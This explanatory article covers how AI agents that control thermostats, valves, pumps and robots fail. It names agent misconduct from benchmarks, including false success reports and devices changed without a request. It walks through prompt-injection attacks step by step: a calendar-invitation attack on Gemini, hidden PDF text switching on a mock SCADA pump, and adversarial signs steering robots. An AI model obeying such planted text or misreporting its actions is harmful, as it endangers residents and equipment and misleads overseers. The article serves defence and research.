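# How AI agents that control physical devices fail: prompt injection, compromised tools, outdated memory and spreading physical effects

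## How a language model's output moves a machine

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, repeatedly reads information, chooses an action and receives the result. Many agents act only on files and websites, but others send commands to thermostats, door locks, pumps, valves and robots, where an error can leave a building unheated or a door open. Such errors can happen when the model misreads a request or the agent acts on outdated information. An attacker can also cause them by planting instructions in the text that the model processes, or by tampering with the software between the model and the device. The effects of one wrong command can spread because pumps, fans and boilers depend on each other.

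Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, includes building automation, industrial control and physical access control in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology Security*. It began revising the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). The 2023 guide attributes many of the differences between OT and office computing to the fact that logic running in OT acts directly on the physical world.

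### From a request to a warmer room

Suppose someone types "make the meeting room warmer" to an agent that can control a building's heating. The command path is the chain of steps from those words to the heating valve.

Ordinary software first assembles the model's input from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the building's current state, and the request. A tool is a function that the model can call through the software. In Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation platform, each tool has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema listing the parameters it accepts. The model outputs either prose or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives values for its parameters. The software checks those values against the schema, runs the function, and adds the result or an error message to the text for the model's next turn. The platform's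 sample code allows this loop to run up to ten times per request.

The tool call has to specify two things that the request left open. It has to turn "warmer" into a number, such as a rise from 21 °C to 23 °C in the setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. It also has to turn "the meeting room" into an address in the heating system, which is harder than it sounds. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, describes building data as scattered, with cryptic, vendor-specific names and missing metadata. If the room is matched to the wrong address, the call is still well formed but heats a different room.

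The call then goes to a server. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate servers. *BACnet MCP Server*, an open-source package, uses MCP to connect agents to BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment. BACnet represents a device as a set of objects, such as an analog input for a temperature reading or a binary output for a switch. Each object has properties, including "presentValue", which holds its current value. The package offers one tool for reading properties and another for writing them. To raise the meeting room to 23 °C, the agent would write 23 to the "presentValue" of the object that holds that room's setpoint.

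The write tool takes a network address, a port, an object, a property and the new data, which is sent as a string. It has no parameter for a unit or a permitted range. Every parameter has a default, so according to the published definition, a call with no arguments would write 1.0 to the first analog value on the default device.

Cheap devices often need an extra translation step because they don't have enough storage for an MCP server. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) puts even a minimal server at roughly 80 to 120 kilobytes of compiled code, while many household devices run on chips with 32 to 64 kilobytes of program storage. A bridge program on a larger computer can receive the MCP call and send the device a much shorter message.

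In the meeting room, a controller near the equipment receives the 23 and stores it as its new setpoint. It subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint to get the error, *e*. A common design, the proportional-integral controller, then computes the valve opening as

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt

The controller computes both terms without the language model. The first is proportional to the current error, and the second adds up the error over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain Kp is 20 percentage points per degree and the room has been steady at 21 °C. Raising the setpoint to 23 °C makes *e* equal to 2, so the first term opens the valve by a further 40 percentage points. As the room warms, that term shrinks, and the second supplies the opening needed to keep the room at 23 °C.

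An actuator turns the controller's signal into a physical change. Here the actuator is a small motor that lifts the valve to let hot water flow through the heating coil. The air warms over the next few minutes, and a sensor sends the new temperature to the controller. The agent can fetch the same reading as text through the read tool.

In factories and larger plant rooms, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators by fixed logic. Supervisory software oversees the controllers and lets operators watch readings, change schedules and receive alarms. In a building, this software is called the building management system. Waterworks and pipelines use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems for similar work, often across many sites.

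Some equipment also has interlocks, which are fixed rules or devices that block or stop an action under dangerous conditions, whatever command arrives. For example, a boiler cut-out shuts off the burner above a certain water temperature, whether the command to heat the water came from an engineer, a timer or a language model.

The effect of a write depends largely on which object the agent writes to. If the agent changes a setpoint, the controller still calculates how to run the equipment, and a mistaken setpoint of 23 wastes some fuel and reduces comfort. A write to an output can bypass that calculation, because the output may directly switch on a pump. The sample requests for *BACnet MCP Server* use the same write tool to write a number to an analog value and to set a binary output to true.

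### What the model has to go on

A language model takes in text as one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments. Software marks which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to treat these parts differently. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence. The model has no mechanism that keeps instructions separate from information, unlike a database, which can keep a command separate from the values it works on.

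*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes an office experiment in which the prompts combined the task with temperatures, a description of where people were sitting, past readings and workers' feedback on comfort. Feedback such as "I am cold" is data about the room, but someone else writes it, and the same field could also contain an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

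The model also receives information about the room only as text, with no continuous connection to the thermometer. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the documentation for linking the platform to AI apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, describes a plain-text snapshot of device states that an owner can open to check what the app receives. The integration does not support MCP notifications, which a server could use to report a change. If someone opens a window after the snapshot, the app does not receive that information until it reads the state again or a person mentions it.

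A tool result that confirms a write shows only that the value was written. The valve may have stuck, or the address may have belonged to a device in a storeroom instead of the intended room. The agent will have no evidence of either problem unless it reads a relevant sensor after the room has had time to respond.

### Where agents sit in an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which groups equipment into levels from the machinery up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, uses the version below. The right-hand column loosely matches each level to the meeting room.

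| Level | What sits there | In the meeting-room example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Thermometer, valve motor |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | The room's heating controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including SCADA and operator screens | The operator's screen for the heating plant |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including stores of past readings | The building management system's central server |
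| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Email, calendars, the AI app |

According to CISA, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the OT network. Narrower predictive models do the machine-learning work at lower levels, such as spotting a failing motor. In this arrangement, readings pass up to the higher levels and a person relays any decision back down.

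A write tool lets an agent send commands down to equipment without a person relaying them. If an agent at the office level can write to a level 1 controller, a calendar entry, a supplier's manual or an email can help cause a valve to move. Depending on how the agent is connected, the command may also bypass the operators and software at levels 2 and 3 that would otherwise have seen the change coming. An agent that has to submit its setpoints to the building management system remains subject to that system's limits and logs, but one that writes directly to a controller's network address may not be.

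Language models are currently too slow for the fastest control loops. One chiller-control framework in the review by Neubauer and colleagues takes about two seconds per control step. That is fast enough for deciding which chiller to run, since those decisions play out over minutes, but some control loops in heating and cooling equipment have cycles of under a second. An agent is therefore best suited to choosing setpoints, while a conventional controller handles the continuous control.

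### Connections that already exist

Home users can set up a command path in an afternoon. As of late 2026, Home Assistant provides step-by-step instructions for connecting Claude, ChatGPT and several coding agents. One set of tools controls only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. A second set, for administrators, can read everything and perform any action on the platform. The main connection requires an administrator account and offers both sets by default, with its read-only option off. Claude asks for permission before using a tool unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool. Cloud-based apps also need to reach the home over the internet, so the command path may run outside the building and back.

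In *I Let the OpenClaw AI Control My Smart Home*, Pierre-Gilles Leymarie describes connecting the autonomous agent OpenClaw to a real house through Gladys Assistant, the home-automation project he founded. He kept the agent on an isolated cloud machine because of its reputation for security problems. This isolation protects the home server's files and software but does little to protect the lamps and heaters, because the purpose of the trial was to let the agent control them.

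*BACnet MCP Server* connects language models to equipment in larger buildings. Version 0.4.0 was published on 27 September 2026. Its developers intend it for building management and industrial control as well as simpler automation, and their sample configuration names two devices, "Boiler" and "Valve". Its publication shows that the connection is easy to make, but not how many buildings use it.

Most research prototypes do not control real equipment. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) gave a coordinating agent and 11 specialist agents a total of 72 MCP tools for running a simulated building, and tested the system in 3,975 runs. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested a household energy agent on 120 user queries, using data from four real homes but simulating the changes to devices.

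Sawada and colleagues went furthest in testing a system in a working building. They rented a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama with seven air-conditioning units and an average of 18.6 people at work, and reported energy savings of up to 47.92 per cent. A person was still part of the command path, because the system sent its recommended setpoints to the occupants, who could apply them at the thermostats.

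Neubauer and colleagues found only four studies at pilot level among their 66, two of them on the Yokohama office, and none that reported sustained operation. They also found four studies in which the model's commands took effect immediately, in low-stakes tasks such as setting comfort temperatures. No study let a model act without human oversight where safety was directly at stake, as in an emergency boiler shutdown. Their search ended in March 2026 and covered peer-reviewed work, which they note trails engineering practice, so these counts are a poor guide to what hobbyists and companies have since connected to language models.

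### Wrong belief, wrong command, harmful effect

"Failure" on a command path can mean three different events. A wrong belief is a false statement about the equipment or its surroundings in the text that an agent acts on or produces. Using the term does not imply that the agent has a mind. A wrong command is one that a properly informed operator would not have wanted sent. A harmful physical effect is injury, damage or the loss of a service such as heating. These events often occur in that order, but any of them can occur without the others.

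A snapshot may record the meeting room's temperature as 19 °C when it is really 21 °C. If the only request that afternoon is about the lights, the false reading leads to no command.

A model can also issue a bad command when its information is correct. In a preliminary trial, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, four hypothetical room temperatures of 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C and a cooling target of 22 °C. They asked it how far to open each room's cooling valve on a scale from 0 to −100. The model answered −30, −20, −60 and −20. It therefore assigned more cooling to the room three degrees below the target than to the room one degree above it. Only about 30 per cent of the trials produced values in a consistent order of size.

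Even with real equipment, a wrong command can have no effect. Yang gives the example of a model that is asked to "raise the temperature to 72" and sends 72 to a device that expects degrees Celsius. A thermostat with an upper limit of 30 °C would reject the value. It would accept a smaller mistake, such as 26 °C, but a room warms slowly enough that somebody might notice and turn it down. A lock or a robot arm acts too quickly for that. A correct command can also end in harm, for example if an agent orders a heating valve to close and the valve jams open.

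A command can run successfully and still be wrong, and software can easily miss the mistake. Neubauer and colleagues use the phrase "executable but wrong" for building-energy workflows that run without reporting an error but contain incorrect geometry, schedules or equipment relationships. Similarly, a tool call can contain a valid address and a valid number, and return a confirmation, but still be the wrong command.

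The distinction also affects how to read test results. He and Jazizadeh's agent was accurate on 86 per cent of device-control queries, but it was not connected to real appliances, so the other 14 per cent were only errors in its responses. Jiang and colleagues connected their tools to a simulated building, yet their accuracy scores cover plans, choices of agent and tool, and parameters. These scores measure how often an agent gets a command wrong, while how often a wrong command does damage depends on the controller, interlocks and equipment that receive it.

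## Wrong commands without an attacker

An unprovoked error is a wrong command, or a false report about a command, that occurs even though the request was honest and nobody has tampered with the agent's text, tools or memory. These errors can occur anywhere on the path from the request to the agent's final report, and the table follows that order.

| Error | Where it arises | Device example |
|---|---|---|
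| Misread request | Interpreting the person's words | Someone asks for advice on a heating schedule, and the agent changes the schedule |
| Wrong device | Matching a description to an address | Someone in the kitchen asks for the heater "in my room", and the agent turns on the kitchen heater |
| Wrong unit or scale | Filling in the value | A lamp's brightness runs from 0 to 254. Asked for 50 per cent, the agent sends 50, which gives about 20 per cent |
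| Invented reading | Describing the current state | The agent gives a humidity of 50 per cent without reading the sensor, and leaves the dehumidifier off |
| Impossible request accepted | Checking what the equipment can do | The kitchen has no heat pump, so the agent runs the one in the living room |
| Wrong timing | Working out when to act | The agent miscalculates when the washing machine will finish and starts the dryer too early |
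| False success | Reporting the result | The agent schedules a fan speed but not the command that turns the fan on, then confirms that the fan will run |

An invented reading differs from an outdated one, which was true when the agent received it.

Wrong-device errors are common partly because people rarely give a device's full name. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) used 1,632 spoken household requests to test 16 models that accept sound and images. Some speakers named the device, while others pointed at it, described its noise or said "my room". In a closer analysis of four models, about half of the wrong choices after a pointing gesture were the device nearest the speaker's hand or body. When a speaker facing the camera said "on my right", three of the four models chose wrongly more than 70 per cent of the time, because the speaker's right is on the left of the image.

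Abbreviations cause similar problems in larger buildings. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system at the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies that answers questions about building sensors. The model interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next, and it often diagnosed the wrong component.

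### SimuHome: a simulated home that responds to commands

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests household agents in a simulated home, so that researchers can check what state the home ends up in. Some earlier tests compared the agent's commands with an answer key. The simulated home has 17 types of device, modelled on Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate. Each room has a temperature, humidity, light level and dust level.

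Ten times per simulated second, the program updates temperature, humidity and dust in two steps:

x′ = x + Σ Δxᵢ

x_new = x′ + α · Δt · (b − x′)

Here x is the current value, Δxᵢ is the change that device i causes in one step, Δt is 0.1 seconds, and b is the value the room settles at when no device is running. The first equation adds up the devices' effects, so two air conditioners cool a room faster than one. The second moves x back towards b at a rate set by α. For temperature, α is 0.0002 per second, so after the heating goes off, half the gap between the room and its baseline closes in about 58 minutes. For humidity, α is 0.01 per second, and half the gap closes in about 69 seconds. An agent that sets an air conditioner to 25 °C and reads the room temperature straight away will therefore still find the old temperature.

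These equations are deliberately simple. The simulated home has no open windows that let heat out and no circuit breaker that trips.

The benchmark has 600 episodes, 50 in each of 12 categories. The categories come from six kinds of request, each in a possible and an impossible version. An impossible request might involve a device that doesn't exist, more cooling from air conditioners already at full power, or a deadline that the washing machine cannot meet. To pass an impossible episode, the agent has to recognise the problem and explain it.

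For most requests that can be carried out, the program compares the final state of the home with the goal, skipping ahead to the scheduled time if necessary. The agent must usually also have looked up the room's devices, so lucky guesses don't count. A language model grades written answers by a majority of three votes. Its verdicts largely agreed with human graders' on a sample of 70 episodes.

Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents, based on 16 models and retrained versions of two of them. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, failed every episode. The table gives results for three of the strongest. Each cell shows the percentage of possible requests completed, then the percentage of impossible requests handled correctly.

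| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98 / 82 | 96 / 78 | 100 / 94 |
| Indirect wish, such as "it feels sticky" | 44 / 44 | 60 / 56 | 80 / 50 |
| Explicit command | 84 / 88 | 76 / 72 | 86 / 92 |
| Action at a set time | 50 / 12 | 44 / 94 | 60 / 100 |
| Action timed by another device's finish | 46 / 34 | 60 / 76 | 72 / 92 |
| Two or more running devices timed together | 34 / 32 | 46 / 50 | 56 / 44 |

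Each category has only 50 episodes, so a single episode moves a score by two percentage points and small differences mean little. GPT-4.1's low score on indirect wishes is also partly due to the grading. The model often dimmed lights gradually over two or three seconds, and the grading program checked the brightness before the change had finished. With a three-second delay before the check, the score rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

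According to the published error counts, GPT-4.1 failed 121 feasible requests that involved acting on devices. In 61 of them it chose the wrong device or command, or skipped a step such as turning a device on before adjusting it. In another 21 it miscalculated a time. When a request was impossible, it usually missed the contradiction. This happened 100 times, 95 of them in scheduling. In other cases it noticed the problem and acted anyway, as with the missing kitchen heat pump.

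Scheduling was hardest partly because the agent gets little feedback. When a device cannot carry out an explicit command, the agent receives an error message and can try again. Across four models that the researchers examined, agents recovered from errors this way in more than 40 per cent of the successful episodes with explicit commands. But the scheduling tool confirms only that it has stored the plan, so the agent receives no error if a command in the plan fails an hour later. Real platforms have the same limitation, since conditions can change between the scheduling and the action.

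In a follow-up experiment, the simulator prompted GPT-4.1 to review its plan every five simulated minutes and to inspect the home after the plan had run. The model corrected only 7 of its 85 scheduling failures. In another experiment, a simulated user told the model that the device was not in the expected state, and it corrected 52 of the 85. A second attempt alone might have fixed some of these, but the difference suggests that the model could often repair a plan once a user reported the failure.

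Feedback does not explain all the failures, because 33 remained even after the model learned of them. Timing two devices together also requires arithmetic on their remaining running times, and 13 of GPT-4.1's 33 failures on that task were miscalculations. Retraining two other models on 204 successful runs did not improve their results on the task. Seo and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is the main bottleneck.

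### Errors in energy management and fault diagnosis

The household energy agent built by He and Jazizadeh, which ran on GPT-4o, shows a similar gap between simple and multi-step tasks. It scored 98 per cent on general support, 97 per cent on remembering preferences, 86 per cent on device control, 77 per cent on energy analysis, 74 per cent on scheduling and 49 per cent on costs.

These figures count a partly correct answer as half a point, so they can exceed the share of fully correct answers. Of the 80 answers about costs, 21 were right, 37 were partly right and 22 were wrong. The scheduling score understates the model's ability because the simulated device interface sometimes returned incomplete lists of existing schedules.

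Some of the mistakes match the kinds in the opening table. The agent labelled figures in kilowatts, a unit of power, as kilowatt-hours, a unit of energy. When asked to recommend an energy-saving schedule, it created one and changed when the devices would run. It did catch some impossible requests. For example, when a user asked it to heat an offline kettle, it suggested checking the connection. When asked to turn off the television when the room was empty, it also noticed that a house had no television, but in one such case it scheduled the lights and air conditioning instead. He and Jazizadeh count this as adaptability, although the user had not asked for either change.

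A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a wrong command, because an agent or technician may act on it. Freeman and colleagues asked GPT-5-chat to diagnose a cooling system that was delivering warm air. One version of the input listed components only by codes such as "CMP-1" and "VLV-3", with their current values. The other added what each component was, its normal range, what it depended on and what a fault in it would cause. In 100 comparisons using the same question, a judge preferred the answer based on the fuller records every time. In one example, the model diagnosed a jammed valve when given only the codes and values. With the fuller records, it identified an expansion valve stuck closed and explained how the loss of refrigerant was overheating the compressor.

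The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was the same model, which may give higher scores to longer answers, and all 100 runs used one scenario. However, a person who reviewed 20 of the results agreed that the fuller records had helped. The experiment supports the idea that missing descriptions lead to poorer diagnoses, but it doesn't measure how often either version was wrong.

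Neubauer and colleagues list six recurring failure modes in their review of language models for heating and cooling:

- Brittle reasoning: a model gives different recommendations on different runs, or names the right fault for the wrong reason.
- Hallucinated logic in generated code: the code runs, but it uses the wrong sensor relationship or time period.
- "Executable but wrong" building models, as described earlier.
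- Plausible but unfaithful explanations: the text sounds convincing but misstates why a controller acted.
- Delays too long for real-time control.
- Dependence on proprietary models: a provider can change a model without notice, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

A correct command can arrive too late, and a model update can introduce errors into a system that previously worked, though these last two problems are not themselves wrong commands. Ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal the first four. The review recommends repeating tests with different wordings and model versions, and checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

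### From an error rate to a daily count

A small error rate adds up when an agent sends many commands. Suppose it sends 50 commands a day, and each has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 64 per cent. On average, the agent sends one wrong command a day.

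The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration. It is higher than the device-control scores above, but benchmark requests may be harder than everyday commands, and one request can take several commands to complete.

In practice, errors may not be independent. If an agent has matched a meeting room to the wrong address, every command for that room goes to that address until someone corrects the match. In an extreme case, such a fault might spoil all 50 commands on two days in every hundred, with no errors on the other days. Each command would still have a 98 per cent chance of being correct, with an average of one error a day. But the chance of any error on a given day would be 2 per cent, instead of 64 per cent for independent errors, and the bad days would be far worse. Freeman and colleagues similarly note that in answers with many parts, one misread constraint tends to spoil everything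 that depends on it.

Most wrong commands are probably harmless. Devices reject some of them, as the recoveries in *SimuHome* show. Others, such as turning on the wrong lamp, have effects that a person can see and reverse at once. The dangerous commands, such as switching off a freezer overnight or unlocking a front door, take effect unnoticed and are hard to undo.

The share of wrong commands that do damage matters as much as the error rate. If it were one in 200, an agent that made one error a day would cause damage about twice a year. Across a thousand homes with such agents, there would be about five cases a day. The household benchmarks cannot show the real share, because their devices are simulated and cannot break.

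### Do newer models remove the problem?

Newer models make fewer of these errors. In *SimuHome*, GPT-4.1 correctly handled 12 per cent of the impossible requests to schedule an action, while GPT-5.1 handled all of them. In tests by Jung and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the user's goal in 63.1 per cent of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.4 per cent. The newer model also identified a device from its sound 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.1 per cent for people.

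Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were less even when it had to combine several clues. It identified the right device in 95.3 per cent of cases when the speaker named it, but in 76.4 per cent when the speaker pointed and 72.4 per cent when the request depended on whose room it was. People scored 97.3 per cent when the speaker pointed and 91.7 per cent when the request depended on the room. When the speaker named the device, the model achieved the goal in 81.0 per cent of cases and people in 82.1 per cent, so some of the shortfall from 100 per cent may come from the test itself. For requests about "my room", though, the model achieved the goal in 57.3 per cent of cases and people in 80.4 per cent.

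Scheduling also remains difficult. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. For device-control tasks, the grading also checks that the agent left unrelated devices unchanged. The table shows the success rates of three models that could query the home and act on it step by step.

| Model | Simple control | Scheduled or triggered actions | All tasks |
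|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 64.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 49.3% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 68.7% | 84.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the 13 models tested. More interaction sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5.4 scored 65.3 per cent on scheduling when it received a summary of the whole home and answered in one go, but 49.3 per cent when it worked step by step. The researchers attribute such drops to early mistakes that carry over into later steps. Interaction helped with vague requests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3 to 91.3 per cent because it could look up the missing details or ask about them. Models were also less reliable in larger homes, which had more rooms and devices to mix up.

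Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current error rates may well be lower. But stronger models can be slower. In *SimuHome*, GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds on average to complete an explicit command, while GPT-4.1 took 23. A household that wants its lights to respond quickly may prefer a faster model that makes more mistakes.

Some causes also lie outside the model. Better reasoning cannot recover a room name that nobody recorded, and if a scheduling tool never reports failures, any model can find out about them only by checking the device later. People may also give a more reliable agent more to do. At 99.8 per cent accuracy, an agent that sends 50 independent commands a day has about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one error. If it sends 500, the chance is about 63 per cent, almost the same as for 50 commands at 98 per cent accuracy.

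## Prompt injection that ends in a device command

An attacker can cause wrong commands by placing text where the agent will process it, without breaking into the device, the network or the agent's software. The model may act on a sentence in an email as if the user had typed it.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker's text enters through the channel that carries the agent's instructions, and indirect when it arrives in material the agent processes for information, such as an email, a web page or a camera image. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) instead defines an injection as direct if the user is the attacker and indirect if the user is the victim. If a stranger tampers with a robot's task queue, the injection is direct under the first definition and indirect under the second, but most of the cases below have the same label under both.

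| Attack | What the attacker does | Device example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Puts an instruction in the channel that carries the agent's tasks | Adds an order to a robot's task queue |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts an instruction in material that the agent processes for information | Sends an email containing an order to open a window |
| Jailbreaking | Gets a model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse | Disguises a request to injure someone as part of a film scene |
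| Ordinary hacking | Exploits a stolen password, an open network or a software flaw | Logs in to a heating controller |

Prompt injection often needs no jailbreak. A request to turn on a boiler is normal unless it comes from the wrong person, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that many jailbreaks fail on robots because the model's plan contains commands that the robot's software cannot run. An injection aimed at an agent with tools avoids this problem more easily, because the tool list already gives the model the names and parameters of valid commands.

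An attacker can also combine ordinary hacking with prompt injection. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes an intruder on a robot's network who adds hidden directives to a task instruction in transit. In the robot design the paper analyses, no component independently checked the meaning of a plan before the commands reached the motors.

For injected text to move a device, three conditions must hold:

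- The agent reads material that an attacker can influence.
- The agent has a tool that can write to a device.
- No check between the model and the actuator stops the command.

The tool that reads the injected prompt and the tool that controls the device can be unrelated. An email tool and a heating tool may each be safe alone, but if an agent has both, a stranger's email can make it change the temperature.

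### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Nassi and colleagues tested Google's Gemini assistants, which could read a user's emails, calendar and files. The mobile app could also control household devices through Google Home. One model, the orchestrator, received the user's request and called specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for Google Home. The attack on the devices had five steps:

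1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. This required only the victim's email address, although the victim's settings determined whether the invitation appeared in the calendar automatically.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent fetched the event titles and passed them to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator listed the events as usual. The title contained an instruction to wait for an everyday reply, such as a word of thanks, before using Google Home.
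5. The victim thanked Gemini, and the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which operated the device.

The instruction could not take effect immediately because of a safeguard in Gemini's design. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, and each agent's working text stayed private, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent directly. But the calendar agent's output, including the malicious title, remained in the orchestrator's conversation. When the user's next message arrived, the orchestrator could call any agent. The delay probably makes the cause harder to spot, since the device moves after a "thank you" rather than after the calendar request.

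The researchers used this method to open windows, switch on a boiler and turn on lights. They tested it only on their own accounts and in their own surroundings, and recorded the results on video. The study shows that the attack worked on a product in public use, but does not report how often it succeeded.

To rate the risk, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from car cybersecurity. They scored likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors: equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. A higher score means an easier attack. For the calendar attack, the average was

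(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which counts as "very likely". They then rated financial, operational, safety and privacy effects and combined the worst of these with the likelihood.

| Outcome | Worst effect | Risk when tested | Estimated risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows open | Critical, for privacy | Critical | Medium |
| Boiler on | Moderate, for safety | High | Low |
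| Lights on or off | Moderate, for safety | High | Low |

The researchers gave the windows the top rating because someone could photograph the resident through them, and rated the danger of burglary one step lower, as severe.

The study's headline figure is that 73 per cent of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but 10 of the 14 threats in its list have that rating, which is 71 per cent. Most of the 14 involve data or messages, such as stolen emails, and only the three in the table operate household devices.

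The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. They note that Gemini's existing defences either failed or were not yet active during their tests. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it the videos. It announced that users now had to confirm sensitive actions, including device control, that the assistant handled links more strictly, and that classifiers looked for malicious instructions in incoming content. In a longer statement, which Nassi and colleagues also published, Google said that it had repeated the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, and that these confirmed the defences worked.

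Nassi and colleagues later estimated that the risk would fall to between very low and medium with five defences they proposed. They did not base this estimate on a retest of Google's changes. One of the defences compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside text and, if the two differ, asks the user to confirm the action. They judged that an attacker would then need an AI expert, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If preparation took weeks instead of months, the score would be about 1.33, and the risk of opened windows would be high instead of medium.

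### A pump that existed only in software

The same mechanism can reach industrial software. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet tested an open-source MCP server for WinCC, a Siemens SCADA system. The blogger built a simple mock-up of WinCC and connected it to the Claude Desktop app, which ran Claude Sonnet 4. The mock-up's "pump" was a named value that could be true or false.

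The blogger asked Claude to summarise an emailed PDF. Its visible text was a request for a salary review, but it also contained small white text on a white background, partly in code, instructing Claude to switch on the pump. Claude wrote an ordinary summary and also called the write tool. In this test, the user had already chosen to always accept the app's permission requests, a habit the blogger attributes to fatigue with them.

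The test used a mock-up, so no real pump ran. The blog post's story of a pump starting at the wrong time and damaging factory machines is an illustration. *The Agentic AI Reckoning*, an episode of the Embedded AI podcast, presents a very similar case as a real accident that caused physical damage at an industrial facility in the first quarter of 2026. The episode's description doesn't name the facility, and its details match the earlier test, including the white text, the encoding, the document summary and the Claude connection. Unless other evidence turns up, the reported accident is best treated as a garbled account of the mock-up.

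In a follow-up, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet put the hidden text in a web page and tested six models that could control a simulated pump. The agent's standing instructions favoured safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the write tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. All six models still switched on the pump. The same text worked on the four open-weight models, which ranged from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different text, and GPT-5 took the most effort. It tended to refuse write operations without explicit permission, so the successful text avoided describing the change as a write.

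The follow-up reports one success per model and no count of failed attempts, so it cannot show how much harder GPT-5 was to manipulate. The agent also had no permission step, which left the model's judgement as the only safeguard. The blogger recommends removing write tools from such agents and blocking writes in the SCADA software.

### Signs, labels and speech

Robots with cameras or microphones can read or hear an attacker's words in their surroundings. Developers cannot simply stop robots from reading text, because a delivery robot may need to read room numbers and a vehicle may need to read road signs.

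In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle. They placed another vehicle in its path, so the right command was to stop. They then put up a sign, either on the obstacle or off to the side, that urged the vehicle to proceed. The table shows how often two models gave the command to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign to the side |
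|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The researchers scored the models' responses to photographs taken by the vehicle's camera under varied lighting and with the obstacle in different positions. The percentages therefore measure wrong commands, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a crash but gave the sign as a reason to move forward.

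The drone test took place in a simulator. The drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear one. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying it was safe, the drone went there in 92 per cent of runs.

Burbano and colleagues used a search program to choose the signs' words, colours and position. They assumed that an attacker knows the robot's task and can test signs on the same model beforehand. In still images of drone landings, GPT-4o chose the attacker's roof 6 per cent of the time when the sign had poor wording but optimised colours and placement, 26 per cent with good wording in plain black and white, and 73 per cent with the full method.

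Simpler notes worked less often. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's workspace containing fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. A model had to decide which item to pick up and where to put it, but the arm never moved. The researchers tested 20 misleading notes and one harmless note with three arrangements of objects, three wordings of the task and three models. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The misleading notes succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B.

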